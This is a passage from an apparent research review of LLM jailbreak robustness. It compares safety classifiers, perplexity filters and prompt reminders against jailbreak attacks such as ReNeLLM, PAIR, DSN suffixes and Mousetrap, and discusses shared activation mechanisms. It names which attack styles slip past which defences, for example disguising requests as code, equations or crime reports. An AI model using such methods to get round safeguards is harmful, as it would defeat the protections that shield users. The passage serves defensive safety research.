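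All five defences worked very well, and almost equally well, against the template-and-suffix attack, but this did not predict how they would perform against the other two attacks. Against PAIR, the reduction in successful attacks ranged from none to almost all. Against ActorBreaker, even the best defence prevented less than two thirds of the successes. Results also differed between models. On Mistral-7B, Self-Reminder reduced the success of all three attacks by only about 15%.

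That attack depends on a fixed template as well as a searched string, so a classifier may recognise the template rather than the string. Luo and Han provide a cleaner comparison between suffixes from DSN, which searches for strings that suppress refusal, and ReNeLLM's readable prompts. The table gives the share of 100 requests on which at least one try succeeded.

| Defence | DSN suffix, Vicuna | ReNeLLM, Vicuna | DSN suffix, GPT-3.5 | ReNeLLM, GPT-3.5 |
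|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 94% | 2% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small prompt classifier) | 60% | 94% | 71% | 96% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 3% | 60% | 3% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 on replies | 13% | 39% | 17% | 41% |
| Safety reminder | 59% | 92% | 3% | 94% |
| Examples of refusals | 68% | 97% | 1% | 97% |

As in the earlier tests with GCG and PAIR, the perplexity filter worked far better against the token strings than against the readable prompts. Classifiers that judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful did better, and WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 substantially reduced the success of both attacks.

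Luo and Han tested 12 single defences in this way. When the defences are ranked by how well they stopped each attack, the correlation between the two rankings on Vicuna is 0.63 (0.82 without the perplexity filter), so a defence that worked well against suffixes also tended to work well against ReNeLLM. On GPT-3.5 the correlation is −0.10, which shows that a relationship found on one model may not hold on another. The difference comes largely from the safety reminder and the examples of refusals, which made GPT-3.5 almost immune to the suffixes but had no effect on ReNeLLM.

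The comparison is slightly unfair to the defences, because ReNeLLM had 80 tries per request and the suffixes had 15. A defence that halves the chance of success on each try makes less difference to an attacker with more tries. But this can't explain the result for the reminder, because in a single run of 20 tries, ReNeLLM succeeded on 60% of requests to Vicuna both with and without it.

Robustness to one attack class also carries over poorly to others when developers change the model's weights. R2D2, which trained the model on GCG strings, helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

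Even harmless instructions can affect one attack and not another. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* instructed models to adopt a personality, then sent them attack prompts that had been prepared without those instructions. When Llama-2-7B was told to be conscientious, the template-and-suffix attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%, while PAIR's fell from 4% to 2% and AutoDAN's stayed at 16%. However, on two other sets of harmful requests, the template-and-suffix attack never succeeded against this model under any of the personalities, so the size of the increase may be specific to the first set.

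Developers can combine defences that have different gaps. Luo and Han put two classifiers in front of the model, added the safety reminder and used three more classifiers to check the reply. On GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, this combination stopped all five attacks they tried, including ReNeLLM, which had succeeded on 52% of requests against the undefended model. It also rejected 7.6% of the harmless prompts in a deliberately borderline set. None of the attacks was adapted to the combined defence, so the result covers known attacks from several classes but not an attacker who knows the defence.

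### Does surviving one attack limit the damage from another?

The ten-model table shows that robustness to one attack class does not guarantee robustness to another. The template-and-suffix attack never worked on o1-mini, while ReNeLLM succeeded 68.5% of the time. On GPT-5.4-mini without defences, DSN suffixes succeeded on 2% of requests and ReNeLLM on 52%.

The prediction also fails in the other direction. In the tests with personalities, neither PAIR nor AutoDAN ever succeeded on Llama-3-8B under the default settings, but the template-and-suffix attack succeeded on 88% of requests. The rankings for PAIR and the template-and-suffix attack had a correlation of 0.80 in that study, so even when two attacks are highly correlated, surviving one is no reassurance about the other. Meta-SecAlign was nearly immune to standard injections, but readable attacks and token searches written by AI agents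 both succeeded against it.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, show that the bound fails even within readable attacks. They built a system in which AI agents read jailbreak papers and turn each method into working code. It reproduced 30 attacks, none of them a token-level search, with success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average. They then ran all 30 on ten models, using the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published and GPT-4o as the judge.

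GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked by far the most robust. The 30 attacks succeeded on 9.13% of requests on average, and 15 of them never succeeded. But Mousetrap, which hides the request behind steps that the model has to undo, worked on 82% of requests, and an attack that embeds the request in a crime report worked on 51.1%. These two attacks account for almost half of the average. A tester who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would miss both 69% of the time.

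GPT-5.1 also resisted some attacks and not others, but the pattern was different. Six attacks, including TAP, never worked on it, while another worked on 94% of requests. Attacks that write the request as code, an equation or a database query succeeded on GPT-5.1 65.2% of the time and on GPT-OSS-120B 2.1% of the time. Which model is more robust therefore depends on which attacks are considered. Fang and colleagues gave each attack the number of tries used in its original paper, so the percentages don't compare attacks with the same number of tries. The bound still fails, because an attacker can choose the attack that works and use as many tries as it needs.

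The first of the three claims has weak support, the second holds for some defences and models, and the third is false for the attack classes tested so far.

### Do different attacks share an internal cause?

If every jailbreak worked by disabling the same mechanism, a defence that protected that mechanism would stop them all. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found some evidence of a shared mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They calculated the average difference that one class of jailbreak made to a model's activations. Subtracting that difference while the model ran also made jailbreaks from other, quite dissimilar classes less effective. They also found that successful jailbreaks tended to weaken the model's internal representation of a request as harmful.

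*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Field and Casper, 2024) suggests the opposite. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained detectors to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The detectors were accurate on the kinds of attack in their training data but did poorly on others.

The two results are compatible if a role-play prompt and a token string change different features early in the model's computation but both weaken the signal that leads to refusal. Strengthening that signal would then help against both attacks, while a detector trained on the early features of one would miss the other. Xu and colleagues saw something like this in the activations: successful prompts from each attack formed their own cluster in an early layer, but in a deep layer all the jailbreaks lay together, well apart from ordinary prompts.

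Each of these findings has a less interesting explanation. A correction that pushes a model towards refusal in general will make every attack less successful, whether or not the attacks have a common cause, and may also make the model refuse harmless requests. A detector can fail on new attacks because it learned superficial features of the old ones, even if a common mechanism exists. And jailbreaks may cluster together in the deep layers only because they are all harmful requests and the ordinary prompts are not.

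In the study of personalities, a simple classifier trained on Llama-2-13B's activations just before the reply separated successful from failed attempts almost perfectly (0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average position of the activations under each personality also had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate across six settings. With role prompts that the classifier had not seen, the correlation was 0.61. All of this comes from one attack, so it can't show whether two attacks act on the same mechanism. As with suffix push, the classifier may also be detecting the outcome rather than its cause.

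Hidden State Guard gives more practical evidence because it uses activations to block prompts. On Llama-3-8B, it stopped at least 97% of the otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks. The exceptions were ActorBreaker, at 46%, and translation into other languages, at 49%. Many attacks that use a single English prompt therefore seem to produce similar activation patterns, but attacks spread over a conversation or written in another language often do not.

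### An experiment to settle the rest

Researchers mainly need more models to settle the question about ranking. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 30 models, and these should come from separate families because fine-tuned relatives aren't independent. Luo and Han left out the strongest closed models because attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs, and models that all score zero can't be ranked. Comparing how many tries each attack needs before its first success would still separate some of them.

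To answer the question about defences, the researchers would add the same set of defences to several of these models and tune every attack to every defence. Existing comparisons mostly use attacks that ignore the defence, so they can't show whether a defence resists both classes of attack or whether neither attack has yet been adapted to evade it.

A test of the shared cause would extend the method of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery. The researchers would derive one correction to the activations from successful token strings and another from successful role-play prompts, and adjust their strength until both made the model refuse the same small share of harmless requests. They would then calculate

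cross-protection = (drop in role-play success with the correction from token strings) / (drop in role-play success with the correction from role-play)

If the first correction lowered role-play success from 60% to 45% and the second lowered it from 60% to 10%, cross-protection would be 15/50, or 30%. Researchers would repeat the calculation with the two attacks swapped, and again with a random correction of the same strength as a control. Values near 100% in both directions, with the random correction near zero, would be strong evidence that the two classes depend on the same mechanism. Values close to the random correction's would mean that developers have to defend against each class separately.
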